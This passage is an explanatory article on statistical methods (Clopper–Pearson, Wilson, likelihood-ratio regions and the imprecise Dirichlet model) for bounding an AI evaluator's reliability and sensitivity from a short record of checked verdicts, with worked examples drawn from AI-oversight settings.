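# How to build the set of plausible reliabilities for an AI evaluator from a short track record

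## What a short track record leaves open

An AI evaluator is a model or person that gives verdicts on the outputs of another AI system, such as a language model that grades another model's answers, a classifier that screens generated code for backdoors, or a human reviewer who reads an agent's transcripts. The system being judged is the evaluated system. The overseer is the person or body that decides whether to rely on the verdicts, for instance a developer's safety team or a regulator. To decide sensibly, the overseer has to know how often the evaluator is right. The usual way to find out is to take a sample of outputs, use a slower and more trusted method to label each one as flawed or sound, and compare that trusted label with the evaluator's verdict. A verdict compared in this way is a checked verdict, and an evaluator's checked verdicts together form its track record.

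Many track records are short, and evaluators of quite different quality could by chance get the same percentage right on twenty or thirty checked verdicts. The overseer can rely on one best estimate, or can keep a set of plausible reliabilities and check whether the decision is the same for all of them. Imprecise probability, the study of such sets, offers several ways to build one. The resulting sets do not all contain the same kind of thing, which causes much of the confusion about "the interval" around an evaluator's accuracy.

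### Why trusted labels are scarce

Track records are short partly because expert time is limited. *NewsBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI news reporting, treats expert evaluation as too costly for ongoing assessment and uses AI judges instead, after rounds of adjustment against a set of expert labels. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) compares candidate judges for an AI dental hygiene coach without any expert labels, and acknowledges that this screening cannot show whether any of the judges is correct. The later comparison with an expert will have to use a small pool of responses, because grading many would overburden the expert, who will not always be right either.

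The samples used in practice are correspondingly small. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) works through an example with 80 items for each of three models and 25 human labels for correcting the AI judge. Arawjo's software prints no statistics below 15 labels. By a count that Arawjo cites, only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics, so an overseer reading them will mostly find a bare percentage.

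A track record is even harder to lengthen when the evaluated system is more capable than the person who would supply the labels. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that human supervision scales badly when an agent acts faster than a person can review or works outside the reviewer's expertise, and that open-ended agent work often lacks intermediate steps that anyone can verify separately. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in four oversight games, in which the success rate of every protocol fell as the overseen system grew stronger. In such cases, money alone will not lengthen the track record, because an overseer who cannot tell whether a proof or a patch is flawed cannot check the evaluator's verdict on it.

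Flawed outputs, the most useful part of the record, may also be rare. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) simulates pools of 2,000 outputs with as few as 20 human labels, drawn at random, and notes that the number of labels in each true class therefore varies by chance. If one output in ten is flawed, a random sample of 20 contains two flawed outputs on average, but about 12% of such samples contain none. If one in twenty is flawed, that share rises to 36%. An evaluator could get a perfect score on a sample with no flawed outputs, which would leave its ability to detect flaws untested.

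### Twenty checked verdicts

Take an evaluator with 20 checked verdicts, of which 18 were right:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Sound outputs | 1 | 14 | 15 |

The evaluator's accuracy on the record is 90%, but sensitivity and specificity describe it better. Sensitivity is the probability that it flags a flawed output, estimated from the record at 4/5, or 0.80. Specificity is the probability that it passes a sound output, estimated at 14/15, or 0.93. (*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines sensitivity over the correct responses, which swaps the two names.) Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, here 0.73. It equals 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one that flags flawed and sound outputs at the same rate, so that its verdicts carry no information.

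Accuracy can look good even when J is zero. An evaluator that passed every output would have been right on 15 of these 20, which is 75% accuracy, but its sensitivity would have been zero.

For safety, sensitivity usually matters most, because a missed flaw lets something harmful through while a false alarm mainly wastes time. The sensitivity estimate here is based on only five flawed outputs. One more miss would have lowered it to 0.60, and one fewer would have raised it to 1.00. An evaluator that misses half of all flawed outputs in the long run would still catch at least four out of five in about 19% of such tests. One that misses only one in twenty would miss at least one out of five in about 23% of them. Either evaluator could therefore plausibly have produced this record.

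The overseer can still be fairly confident from this record that the verdicts carry some information. If the evaluator had picked the five outputs it flagged at random from the twenty, the probability of catching four or more of the five flawed ones would have been 76 in 15,504, or about 0.005. But the record leaves the overseer with very little idea how many flaws the evaluator misses.

Real records look much like this one. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) checks an AI judge of code merges against human labels on 20 cases of a kind that has a definite right answer. The paper gives an accuracy of 85%, a precision of 88.2% and a recall of 93.8%, where recall is the share of good merges that the judge accepted. It follows from the underlying counts that only four of the merges were bad and that the judge rejected two of them. In the terms used here, that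 is a specificity of 15/16 and a sensitivity of 2/4. The paper's main validation, on a separate set of 292 cases, looks far more reassuring because the judge accepted no bad merges, and the paper's headline result rests on that set. But an overseer who had only the 20 cases and read only the percentages would not learn that the judge accepted half of the bad merges.

Additional labels on flawed outputs would help more than additional labels in general. Lee and colleagues estimate the two rates separately, each from the outputs of one true class. They begin with a pilot of about 10 verdicts per class and then decide where to direct the remaining labelling effort. The running record has enough sound outputs for such a pilot but only half the flawed outputs required.

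### Credal sets, and lower and upper probability

*Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a standard example. An urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. What is the probability that the next marble drawn is blue?

There are 61 possible compositions, from no blue marbles to sixty, and each one fixes a probability for every colour. If nothing favours one composition over another, one can keep all 61 distributions. A set of probability distributions treated as admissible in this way is called a credal set. The encyclopedia compares it to a committee whose members each hold one complete and precise opinion.

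The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. Every member gives red a probability of 1/3, so its lower and upper probabilities are both 1/3. Blue and yellow each have a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 2/3. Lower probabilities do not add up as ordinary probabilities do. The lower probabilities of blue and yellow sum to 0, but "blue or yellow" has a lower probability of 2/3 because every member gives it 2/3. The upper probability of an event equals 1 minus the lower probability of its opposite, so the lower probabilities determine the upper ones and vice versa. For example, "not blue" has a lower probability of 1/3 because the red marbles are there in any case, so blue has an upper probability of 2/3.

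The bounds are a summary and so lose information, according to the encyclopedia. For example, bounds of 0 to 2/3 for both blue and yellow don't, on their own, show that each extra blue marble means one fewer yellow marble.

To learn from evidence, we condition each distribution in the set on what happened, by the ordinary rules of probability, and drop any that gave the observed event zero probability. Awkwardly, this barely narrows the bounds in the urn example. Suppose we draw a blue marble and put it back. This rules out the composition with no blue marbles, so the lower probability of blue rises from 0 to 1/90. But each remaining composition gives the same chance of blue on the next draw as before, so the upper probability is still 2/3. A hundred more blue draws in a row would not change either bound.

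An evaluator with an unknown reliability is an urn of this kind. An overseer who discarded only the reliabilities that the record strictly rules out would learn almost nothing, however many verdicts were checked. The overseer can fix this in two ways. One is to add a rule that also discards a reliability if the record would be too surprising under it. The other is to have each committee member spread its belief over all the reliabilities and shift the weights as verdicts come in. The two methods produce different objects, although people call both of them intervals.

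### Three meanings of "an interval on accuracy"

The discarding rule produces a *parameter region*, the set of values for the evaluator's true long-run reliability that remain plausible given the record. One common version, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, drops a reliability if it would produce a score at least as high as the observed one less than 2.5% of the time, or a score at least as low less than 2.5% of the time. For 18 right out of 20, the interval runs from 0.68 to 0.99. The 95% describes the procedure, which would capture the true reliability in at least 95% of cases if an overseer applied it to many evaluators. The interval doesn't assign probabilities to the values inside it, so it doesn't imply that 0.70 is as likely as 0.90.

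The richer committee produces a *set of distributions over the reliability*. Each member starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each reliability is, and uses Bayes' rule to reweight it in light of the record. The result is the member's posterior. The overseer can then ask each member how strongly the record supports a claim about the evaluator, such as "its reliability is above 0.8", and collect the range of answers. A simple version treats each prior as a small number of imaginary verdicts. This number is called the caution parameter, s, and is set to 2 here. The most pessimistic member counts both imaginary verdicts as wrong, which gives 18 right and 4 wrong. With a beta distribution, the standard curve for such counts, this member gives the claim a probability of 0.63. The most optimistic member has 20 right and 2 wrong, and gives it 0.94. The ends of this interval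 are degrees of support for the claim, and are easy to mistake for reliabilities because both are written as numbers between 0 and 1.

*Next-verdict bounds* are the lower and upper probability that the evaluator's next verdict is right. If a of n past verdicts were right, the bounds are a/(n + s) and (a + s)/(n + s). For 18 right out of 20 and s = 2, they are 18/22 and 20/22, or 0.82 and 0.91. Bernard's *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2006), a set of lectures on one of the main methods for finding such bounds, distinguishes these predictions from inferences about the unknown long-run chances. It shows that the same bounds follow without a long-run reliability in the model, if one assumes only that the order of the verdicts, past and future, makes no difference. The standard example, from Walley's *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, is predicting the colour of the next marble from a bag whose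 contents are at first completely unknown. Coolen and Augustin's *Learning from multinomial data* offers a rival method that also gives lower and upper probabilities for a future observation.

One short record has yielded three ranges: 0.68 to 0.99, 0.63 to 0.94, and 0.82 to 0.91. They do not contradict each other, and being the narrowest does not make the last one the most informative. Each committee member's probability for the next verdict is the average of its distribution over the reliability. The next-verdict bounds therefore measure how far apart the members' averages are and leave out how uncertain each member is. The pessimist's distribution has an average of 0.82 and a standard deviation of 0.08, which is about as large as the 0.09 gap between the bounds.

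The widths also depend on different settings. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% widens the parameter region but doesn't change the next-verdict bounds. Raising s widens the next-verdict bounds but doesn't change the parameter region. The interval for the claim about reliability also depends on the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 moves both probabilities close to 1.

Confusing the next-verdict bounds with the parameter region can change what the overseer does. Suppose the policy is to rely on the evaluator only if the lower end of the interval is at least 0.80, and otherwise to escalate cases to a more expensive and more trusted check. The lower end is 0.82 for the next-verdict bounds, so the overseer would rely on the evaluator, but it is 0.68 for the parameter region, so the overseer would escalate. Either could be a reasonable test, but the policy has to specify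 which one to use.

One can turn the parameter region into bounds on the next verdict by giving every surviving reliability equal standing. The probability that the next verdict is right then lies between 0.68 and 0.99. This is a legitimate credal set but a far more cautious one, because a reliability that barely survived the discarding rule affects the lower bound as much as it would if it fitted the record perfectly.

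### Four records compared

The differences are easier to see across records of several lengths. The figures below use the same settings as before, which are 95% for the parameter region and s = 2 for the other two columns.

| Right verdicts | Parameter region | Probability that the reliability exceeds 0.8 | Next-verdict bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 of 1 | 0.03 to 1 | 0.04 to 1 | 0.33 to 1 |
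| 18 of 20 | 0.68 to 0.99 | 0.63 to 0.94 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| 180 of 200 | 0.85 to 0.94 | above 0.999 throughout | 0.891 to 0.901 |

With no record, all three methods give a range from 0 to 1 in every column, because an overseer who has checked nothing has no grounds to exclude a reliability, support a claim or make a prediction. The next-verdict bounds are 0 and 1 for any value of s.

The columns diverge after a single right verdict. The parameter region barely moves, because even an evaluator that is right 3% of the time will sometimes get its only test right. The lower bound for the next verdict, however, has already risen to 1/3. The size of that rise depends entirely on the choice of s. With s = 10, the lower bound would be 1/11.

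When the record grows from 20 verdicts to 200 at the same 90% accuracy, the parameter region shrinks by a factor of about three and a half. This is roughly the square root of ten, as is usual for sampling error. The next-verdict bounds shrink by a factor of about nine, because their width is s/(n + s) and so falls almost in inverse proportion to the length of the record. The ratio between the two widths therefore changes as the record grows, with the next-verdict bounds a bit under a third as wide as the region at 20 verdicts and about a ninth as wide at 200.

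The easiest mistake is to read the bounds in the last row, 0.891 and 0.901, as limits on the evaluator's long-run reliability. They apply only to the probability that the next verdict is correct, which still leaves about a one in ten chance that it is wrong. The same 200 verdicts are compatible with any long-run reliability from 0.85 to 0.94, so that reading would be badly overconfident.

The figures so far concern overall accuracy. For sensitivity, the running record has four flawed outputs flagged out of five, which gives a parameter region from 0.28 to 0.99. The evaluator could therefore miss as many as 72 of every hundred flawed outputs, or fewer than one. The probability that its sensitivity exceeds 0.8 is between 0.10 and 0.74, and the probability that it will flag the next flawed output is between 0.57 and 0.86.

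### What a single uniform prior hides

The more familiar way to handle a short record is to use one prior instead of a set. The traditional choice is the uniform prior, which treats every reliability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. Under this prior, if the evaluator got *a* of its first *n* verdicts right, the probability that its next verdict is right is (*a* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

The formula gives 1/2 for an evaluator that nobody has ever checked, and also for one that was right on 100 of 200 outputs (101/202). Bernard lists this among the difficulties of single priors, and it affects every prior that treats right and wrong symmetrically, including the uniform prior. Next-verdict bounds with s = 2 distinguish the two cases, because they run from 0 to 1 for the unchecked evaluator and from 0.495 to 0.505 for the other.

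An overseer would want to treat these evaluators very differently. If half of the 200 outputs were flawed and half sound, an accuracy of 1/2 means a Youden's J of zero, so the second evaluator has performed about as well as a coin flip, and there is good reason to drop it. The unchecked evaluator might be excellent, so it makes sense to check some of its verdicts. An overseer who sees only the same number for both can't tell which evaluator to drop and which to check.

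Defenders of single priors have a good reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses under the name of resiliency. The two probabilities of 1/2 respond differently to new evidence. One more right verdict moves the unchecked evaluator's probability to 2/3, but the well-tested evaluator's only to 102/203. So the shape of the whole distribution reflects the amount of evidence, and that information is lost only when someone reduces the distribution to one number. That seems right, but the encyclopedia responds that ordinary expected-value reasoning makes the same reduction. For a simple bet on the next outcome it uses only the average, so it cannot justify preferring to bet on the well-tested option over the unknown one. A rule that gave extra weight to resilient probabilities could justify that preference, but it would depart from orthodox theory about as far as credal sets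 do.

A more practical objection to relying on one prior is that there are several respectable ones, and they disagree on a short record. Bernard's lectures list a number that statisticians have proposed to express ignorance. For the running record's sensitivity, the uniform prior gives the next flawed output a 0.71 chance of being caught, a prior due to Jeffreys gives 0.75, and one due to Haldane gives 0.80, the raw frequency. With only five verdicts, the choice of prior can therefore change the expected number of missed flaws from 20 in a hundred to 29. On a record of 180 right out of 200, the choice makes little difference, because the same three priors agree to within half a percentage point.

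A set of priors shows this disagreement, but its width doesn't fully measure how good the evidence is. In the encyclopedia's example, one witness reports that a coin favours heads and another, equally reliable, reports that it favours tails. The evidence is plentiful but doesn't justify a narrow interval. The formula s/(n + s) depends only on the number of verdicts. Two batches of 100 checked verdicts, one with 99 right and the other with 81, would give the overseer the same bounds, 0.891 to 0.901, as two batches with 90 right in each.

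## Likelihood-ratio regions: keeping every reliability that explains the record well enough

An overseer can decide which reliabilities to discard by comparing how well each one explains the record with how well the best-fitting one does. The reliabilities that are kept form a likelihood-ratio region. This method uses only the probability of the observed record, whereas the Clopper–Pearson interval also uses the probabilities of scores the evaluator didn't get.

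Let θ be a candidate for the evaluator's true reliability. If the verdicts are independent and each is right with probability θ, a sequence with *a* right verdicts and *n* − *a* wrong ones has the probability

L(θ) = θ^a × (1 − θ)^(n − a).

Statisticians call this the likelihood of θ. The slope of its logarithm is a/θ − (n − a)/(1 − θ), which is zero at θ = a/n, so the raw frequency is the best-fitting value. The relative likelihood of any other value is

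R(θ) = L(θ) / L(a/n).

R(θ) equals 1 at the best value of θ and falls steadily on either side. The region contains every θ for which R(θ) is at least some threshold α.

### The running record

For 18 right out of 20, R(θ) = (θ/0.9)^18 × ((1 − θ)/0.1)^2. A reliability of 0.80 has a relative likelihood of 0.48, so the record would be about half as probable under 0.80 as under 0.90. The relative likelihood is 0.10 at 0.70 and 0.0006 at 0.50. With α = 0.147, the region runs from about 0.72 to 0.98. The two ends have no neat formula, but a few lines of code can find them by trial and error.

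For sensitivity, the evaluator flagged four of five flawed outputs, so R(θ) = (θ/0.8)^4 × (1 − θ)/0.2, and the same threshold gives a region from about 0.37 to 0.99. An evaluator that misses half of all flawed outputs has a relative likelihood of 0.38, which is well inside the region. For specificity, the evaluator left 14 of 15 sound outputs unflagged, and the region runs from 0.74 to just under 1.

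The method also extends to Youden's J, which matters again when the overseer uses the record to correct the evaluator's tally of flaws. The flawed and the sound outputs are separate samples, so the relative likelihood of a pair of rates is the product of their individual relative likelihoods. The overseer keeps a value of J if at least one pair that yields it has a product of 0.147 or more. The values kept run from about 0.28 to 0.96. Calculating J from the lower ends of the two separate regions would give 0.37 + 0.74 − 1 = 0.11, which is too pessimistic by this standard because that pair of rates has a relative likelihood of only about 0.02.

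### Where the threshold comes from

The threshold of 0.147 corresponds to a 95% confidence level. Samuel Wilks showed in 1938 that, for a long record, −2 ln R at the true reliability approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. Such a variable stays below 3.84, the square of 1.96, 95% of the time, and −2 ln R is at most 3.84 when R is at least e^(−1.92), or 0.147. For 99% confidence, the threshold would be 0.036.

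We can also interpret α without a long record or a confidence level, by treating the likelihood ratio itself as the measure of evidence. Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, name Richard Royall and A. W. F. Edwards among the classical sources for this reading. A threshold of 0.147, the usual 95% standard, discards a reliability if the best-fitting one makes the record more than 6.8 times as probable. That is slightly weaker evidence than three heads in a row, which are 8 times as probable with a two-headed coin as with a fair one. *Construction of Confidence Intervals* (2018) examines a region with that ratio of 8, or α = 1/8. For 18 of 20, it would run from 0.71 to 0.98, which is hardly different from the region at 0.147.

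The pure likelihood reading gives no guarantee about how often the region will contain the true reliability. An overseer who wants such a guarantee needs Wilks's approximation to hold, and on a short record it may not. The problem is clearest when the evaluator has made no mistakes.

### A perfect record

If all *n* verdicts are right, the best-fitting reliability is 1, which gives the record a probability of 1. The relative likelihood is then simply θ^n. Setting this equal to α and taking the *n*th root gives the lower end of the region:

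lower bound = α^(1/n).

For a perfect record, the upper end is always 1. With α = 0.147, the lower bound is 0.68 for 5 correct out of 5, 0.91 for 20 out of 20 and 0.98 for 100 out of 100. A single miss lowers the bound sharply, from 0.68 to 0.37 in five trials and from 0.91 to 0.80 in twenty.

If the evaluator catches all n flawed outputs in its record, the lower bound on its sensitivity is roughly 1 − 1.92/n. To support a sensitivity of at least 0.99, it would have to catch about 190 flawed outputs without a miss. If one output in ten is flawed, the overseer would have to label about 1,900 outputs to find that many.

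The Clopper–Pearson interval has the same form here. It drops a reliability θ if θ^n is below 0.025, so its lower bound is 0.025^(1/n). The two methods differ only in the threshold, but after 5 correct out of 5, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound is 0.48, while the likelihood-ratio bound is 0.68.

### How often each interval misses the truth

With five flawed outputs, only six scores are possible, so one can calculate exactly how often a method's region misses the true value. If the evaluator's true sensitivity is 0.68, it will catch all five flawed outputs 14.5% of the time, and the likelihood-ratio region will then start at 0.681, just above the true value. It will catch none or one 3.9% of the time, and the region will then lie entirely below the true value. The supposedly 95% region therefore contains the true value only 82% of the time. If the true sensitivity is 0.90, the region contains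 it 99% of the time.

The problem remains with a record of 20 verdicts. An evaluator with a true accuracy of 0.90 gets all 20 right 12% of the time, and the region's lower end is then 0.908, which excludes the true accuracy. Unusually low scores can also produce a region that excludes it, so overall the region contains the true accuracy 87% of the time. *Construction of Confidence Intervals* reports a similar pattern with 100 observations and α = 1/8, where coverage is mostly similar to that of the Clopper–Pearson interval but in places falls well below the nominal level.

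The Clopper–Pearson interval's coverage never falls below its stated level. *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025) gives the formula in terms of beta distributions. For 18 of 20, the lower end is 0.68, the point below which a beta distribution with parameters 18 and 3 has 2.5% of its probability. The upper end is 0.99, the point above which a beta distribution with parameters 19 and 2 has 2.5%. To guarantee this coverage, the interval has to be wide. In the example with a true sensitivity of 0.68 and five flawed outputs, it misses the truth only if the evaluator catches none of them, so it covers the truth 99.7% of the time, although the overseer asked for only 95%.

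The Wilson interval is a popular compromise. It includes a reliability θ if the observed frequency lies within 1.96 standard errors of it, using the standard error that θ implies, √(θ(1 − θ)/n), as *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) explains. At θ = 0.70 and n = 20, the standard error is 0.102, so the observed 0.90 is 1.95 standard errors away and 0.70 is narrowly included. The full interval is 0.70 to 0.97. The simpler textbook method, the Wald interval, calculates the standard error from the observed frequency instead. For this record it runs from 0.77 to 1.03, and after a perfect score it has zero width.

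| Record | Likelihood ratio, α = 0.147 | Wilson, 95% | Clopper–Pearson, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 0.72 to 0.98 | 0.70 to 0.97 | 0.68 to 0.99 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.37 to 0.99 | 0.38 to 0.96 | 0.28 to 0.99 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.68 to 1 | 0.57 to 1 | 0.48 to 1 |
| 20 of 20 | 0.91 to 1 | 0.84 to 1 | 0.83 to 1 |
| 100 of 100 | 0.98 to 1 | 0.96 to 1 | 0.96 to 1 |

Statisticians disagree about whether guaranteed coverage is worth a wider interval. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) says that many regard the Clopper–Pearson interval as the gold standard but many also find it overly conservative. It cites a recommendation by Brown and colleagues to use the Wilson interval, or one based on the Jeffreys prior, for small samples. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) explains that coverage follows a saw-tooth pattern under any method, because the possible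 scores are discrete, and prefers intervals whose coverage stays reasonably close to the nominal level. *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) recommends the Wilson interval for most practical work and Clopper–Pearson when being conservative is essential.

The direction of an interval's error also matters to an overseer, because overrating an evaluator is more dangerous than underrating it. The Wilson interval's coverage can fall short at high reliabilities. If the true sensitivity is 0.965, a single miss in five produces an interval that ends at 0.964, and coverage drops to 84%. The overseer then underrates a good evaluator and wastes some effort on extra checks. When the likelihood-ratio region fails at a true sensitivity of 0.68, it is mostly because a lucky perfect score has made a mediocre evaluator look better than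 it is. For a minimum sensitivity based on five flawed outputs, it therefore seems wise to use the Clopper–Pearson bound, or to present the likelihood-ratio bound purely as a statement about evidence, without attaching a 95% confidence level.

### Relative likelihood in machine learning

*Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (Löhr, Hofman and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to models with millions of parameters. It starts with a classifier that gives each input a probability for every possible label. A version of the classifier is plausible if its likelihood on the training data is at least α times that of the best version. The plausible versions' predictions for a given input form a credal set.

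Nobody can list all the plausible versions of a neural network, so Löhr and colleagues approximate them with 20 networks. They train one as well as they can and stop training each of the others early, when it reaches its own target between α and 1. Networks trained in the ordinary way tend to end up close together, which would make the set too small, so they start each network with an extreme bias toward one label. At first, the networks therefore disagree completely. For each label, the credal set runs from the lowest to the highest probability that any of the 20 networks gives it.

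The researchers tested this on datasets where many people had labelled each item, and used the distribution of those labels as the true distribution. In ChaosNLI, 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, about 50 people labelled each test image. Coverage is the share of test items whose true distribution falls inside the credal set, and average width is the mean difference between a label's upper and lower probabilities.

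| α | ChaosNLI: coverage | ChaosNLI: average width | CIFAR-10: coverage | CIFAR-10: average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.23 |

Lowering the threshold raises coverage but widens the intervals, and how much wider they get for a given gain in coverage depends heavily on the data. On ChaosNLI, 85% coverage required intervals that span more than two thirds of the range from 0 to 1. An ordinary ensemble reached 45% coverage on the same data, with an average width of 0.39, and offered no way to adjust the balance between coverage and width. For a single unknown reliability and a long record, a threshold of 0.2 would correspond to about 93% confidence. The networks' coverage fell short of that on both datasets, so Wilks's conversion from α to a confidence level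 doesn't hold for them.

Wide sets also did worse in a second test, which used the uncertainty of the networks' predictions to detect images unlike those in their training data. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. On photographs of house numbers, the score fell from 0.95 at α = 1 to 0.58 at α = 0.2. When the method is very uncertain about every image, its uncertainty no longer helps to pick out the unfamiliar ones.

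Training many networks takes a lot of computation and is infeasible for the largest models. Hofman and colleagues avoid it with a procedure they call decalibration. They take one trained model and add a constant to its raw score for one label on every input, which raises or lowers the probability of that label. They move the constant further in each direction until the likelihood of the training data falls to α times its original value. The two stopping points give the upper and lower probability of the label. On CIFAR-10, training took about 36 minutes, compared with 3.5 hours for the method of Löhr and colleagues and almost 6 hours for an ordinary ensemble, both of which used ten networks. Decalibration gave a better trade-off than the Löhr method at high coverage and a similar one at medium coverage. It was somewhat worse at recognising unfamiliar images, and at α = 0.6 it did worse than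 guessing.

Decalibration needs only the model's scores, so Hofman and colleagues could apply it to CLIP, a large model that matches images with text, without having its original training data. They measured the likelihood on a separate labelled dataset. An overseer who cannot retrain an AI evaluator but can check some of its verdicts is in a similar position.

### What carries over to an evaluator

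If a model gave every output the same probability of a right verdict, decalibration would reproduce the binomial region, because shifting that one score would move θ, and the likelihood would fall to α at the same two points as before. As with a perfect record, if every training example has the same label, Hofman and colleagues' procedure can raise the probability of that label to 1 without reaching the threshold, so only the lower bound is informative.

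The evaluator's case is easier in one respect, because there is only one unknown number at a time. The overseer can therefore compute the region exactly and work out its coverage for every possible true value. The coverage figures for neural networks come from experiments and average over many inputs, so an overseer cannot use them to determine how often a region from five flawed outputs will contain the true sensitivity. The overseer also could not easily repeat those experiments, because trusted labels are scarce.

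Javanmardi, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty*, call a credal set valid if it contains the true distribution, and consider it unrealistic to assume validity in practice. Their remedy uses additional calibration data for which the true label distributions are known. Even a correctly calculated region can exclude the truth, because it includes only the alternatives that the model allows. Hofman and colleagues show an example in which BiomedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, misclassified an image of a melanoma while the credal set around its prediction stayed narrow. The binomial region has a similar limitation because it assumes independent verdicts with a constant reliability. If the five flawed outputs were all variants of the same bug, they would provide less evidence about the evaluator's reliability than the formula assumes.

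### A region without weights

A common objection to likelihood-ratio regions is that they discard information. For the running record, the region includes accuracies of both 0.73 and 0.90, although the record is more than five times as probable under 0.90. An overseer also cannot use the region to find the probability that the accuracy exceeds 0.8, or to derive the kind of next-verdict bounds that a set of priors gives.

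Löhr and colleagues reply that a distribution always assumes more than which candidates are plausible and which are not, so a set is better suited to represent ignorance. Suppose an overseer expresses ignorance with a uniform prior on sensitivity, which gives a probability of 0.5 that the sensitivity is at least 0.5. Another overseer, also trying to express ignorance, puts a uniform prior on the square of the sensitivity, which is the probability of catching two independent flaws in a row. This prior gives a probability of 0.75 that the sensitivity is at least 0.5. The likelihood-ratio region does not depend on the choice of scale, since squaring its ends, 0.37 and 0.99, gives the region for two catches in a row.

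The curve R(θ) also ranks the reliabilities, which the region does not. Raising α to 0.5 shrinks the region for accuracy to 0.80 to 0.96, so an overseer can report several nested regions to show where the support is strongest. An overseer can also turn the curve into lower and upper probabilities. Löhr and colleagues cite Thierry Denoeux's justification of relative likelihood in evidence theory, which is related to imprecise probability. In that theory, the upper probability of a claim is the highest relative likelihood of any value that would make it true. The upper probability that the accuracy is at most 0.8 is 0.48, so the claim that it exceeds 0.8 has a lower probability of 0.52 and an upper probability of 1. This range is wider than the 0.63 to 0.94 obtained with two imaginary verdicts, as one would expect without any prior.

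Whether the missing weights matter depends on the decision. If the policy requires a sensitivity of at least 0.5, the overseer only needs to know whether the whole region meets that requirement, and it doesn't, because its lower end is 0.37. The region is much less helpful if the overseer has to weigh the harm from missed flaws against the effort of extra checks, because it includes anything from about 1 to 63 missed flaws in a hundred and provides no way to average over them. The objection is strong in that case, and an overseer who wants a narrower answer will have to bring in some prior opinion about the evaluator.

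## Sets of Dirichlet priors: the imprecise Dirichlet model

Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model (1996) lets an overseer start from a prior opinion as weak as one or two imaginary verdicts, without deciding whether those verdicts were right or wrong. The model is still used for comparison, and *A New Method for Multinomial Inference using Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2024) lists it among the alternatives to standard Bayesian inference from counts. The next-verdict bounds given earlier for the running record come from this model.

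### Updating a beta prior by counting

A beta prior has two parameters, which act like r imaginary right verdicts and w imaginary wrong ones. They need not be whole numbers. The prior gives a reliability θ a density proportional to

θ^(r − 1) × (1 − θ)^(w − 1).

Bayes' rule multiplies this by the likelihood of the record, θ^a × (1 − θ)^(n − a), so the exponents add. The posterior is therefore another beta distribution, with the real counts added to the imaginary ones to give r + a right verdicts and w + n − a wrong ones.

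The probability that the next verdict is right is the average of the posterior, (a + r)/(n + r + w). If s is the total number of imaginary verdicts and t is the share of them that were right, this becomes

(a + st)/(n + s).

This is a weighted average of the observed frequency, with weight n, and the prior guess t, with weight s. The uniform prior is equivalent to one imaginary right verdict and one imaginary wrong one, so s = 2 and t = 1/2. For 18 right verdicts out of 20, the estimate is then 19/22, or about 0.864.

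### Fixing s and leaving t open

An overseer who knows nothing about the evaluator has no basis for choosing t. Walley's step was to fix only s, keep the priors for every t between 0 and 1, and update each of them by Bayes' rule. The probability of a right verdict rises with t, so its bounds come from letting t approach 0 and 1:

lower bound = a/(n + s), upper bound = (a + s)/(n + s), width = s/(n + s).

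The width is 1 before any checks and 1/2 when n = s. As Bernard points out, s is therefore the number of observations needed to halve the initial imprecision. To bring the width down to 0.05, the overseer needs 19 checked verdicts at s = 1, 38 at s = 2 and 190 at s = 10. (The same bounds result from giving the observed frequency a share n/(n + s) of one's belief and leaving the rest unspecified, which is a form of epsilon-contamination.)

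For the running record, the model gives these answers:

| s | Next verdict is right | Next flawed output gets flagged | Accuracy is at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.857 to 0.905 | 0.667 to 0.833 | 0.79 to 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.818 to 0.909 | 0.571 to 0.857 | 0.63 to 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.600 to 0.933 | 0.267 to 0.933 | 0.01 to 0.99 |
| No upper limit | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

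The last column compares the results from the most pessimistic and most optimistic members of the set. The lower ends move much more than the upper ends as s increases, because an extra wrong verdict changes a record of 18 right and 2 wrong far more than an extra right verdict does.

The set also gives a region for the true accuracy, from the 2.5% quantile of the pessimistic posterior to the 97.5% quantile of the optimistic one. At s = 1, these posteriors are Beta(18, 3) and Beta(19, 2). The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval uses the same two distributions, so the region is exactly that interval, 0.68 to 0.99. At s = 2, it widens to 0.64 to 0.99.

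All of these calculations give every checked verdict the same weight, even if its trusted label is wrong or the verdict is two years old.

### Sorting the errors more finely

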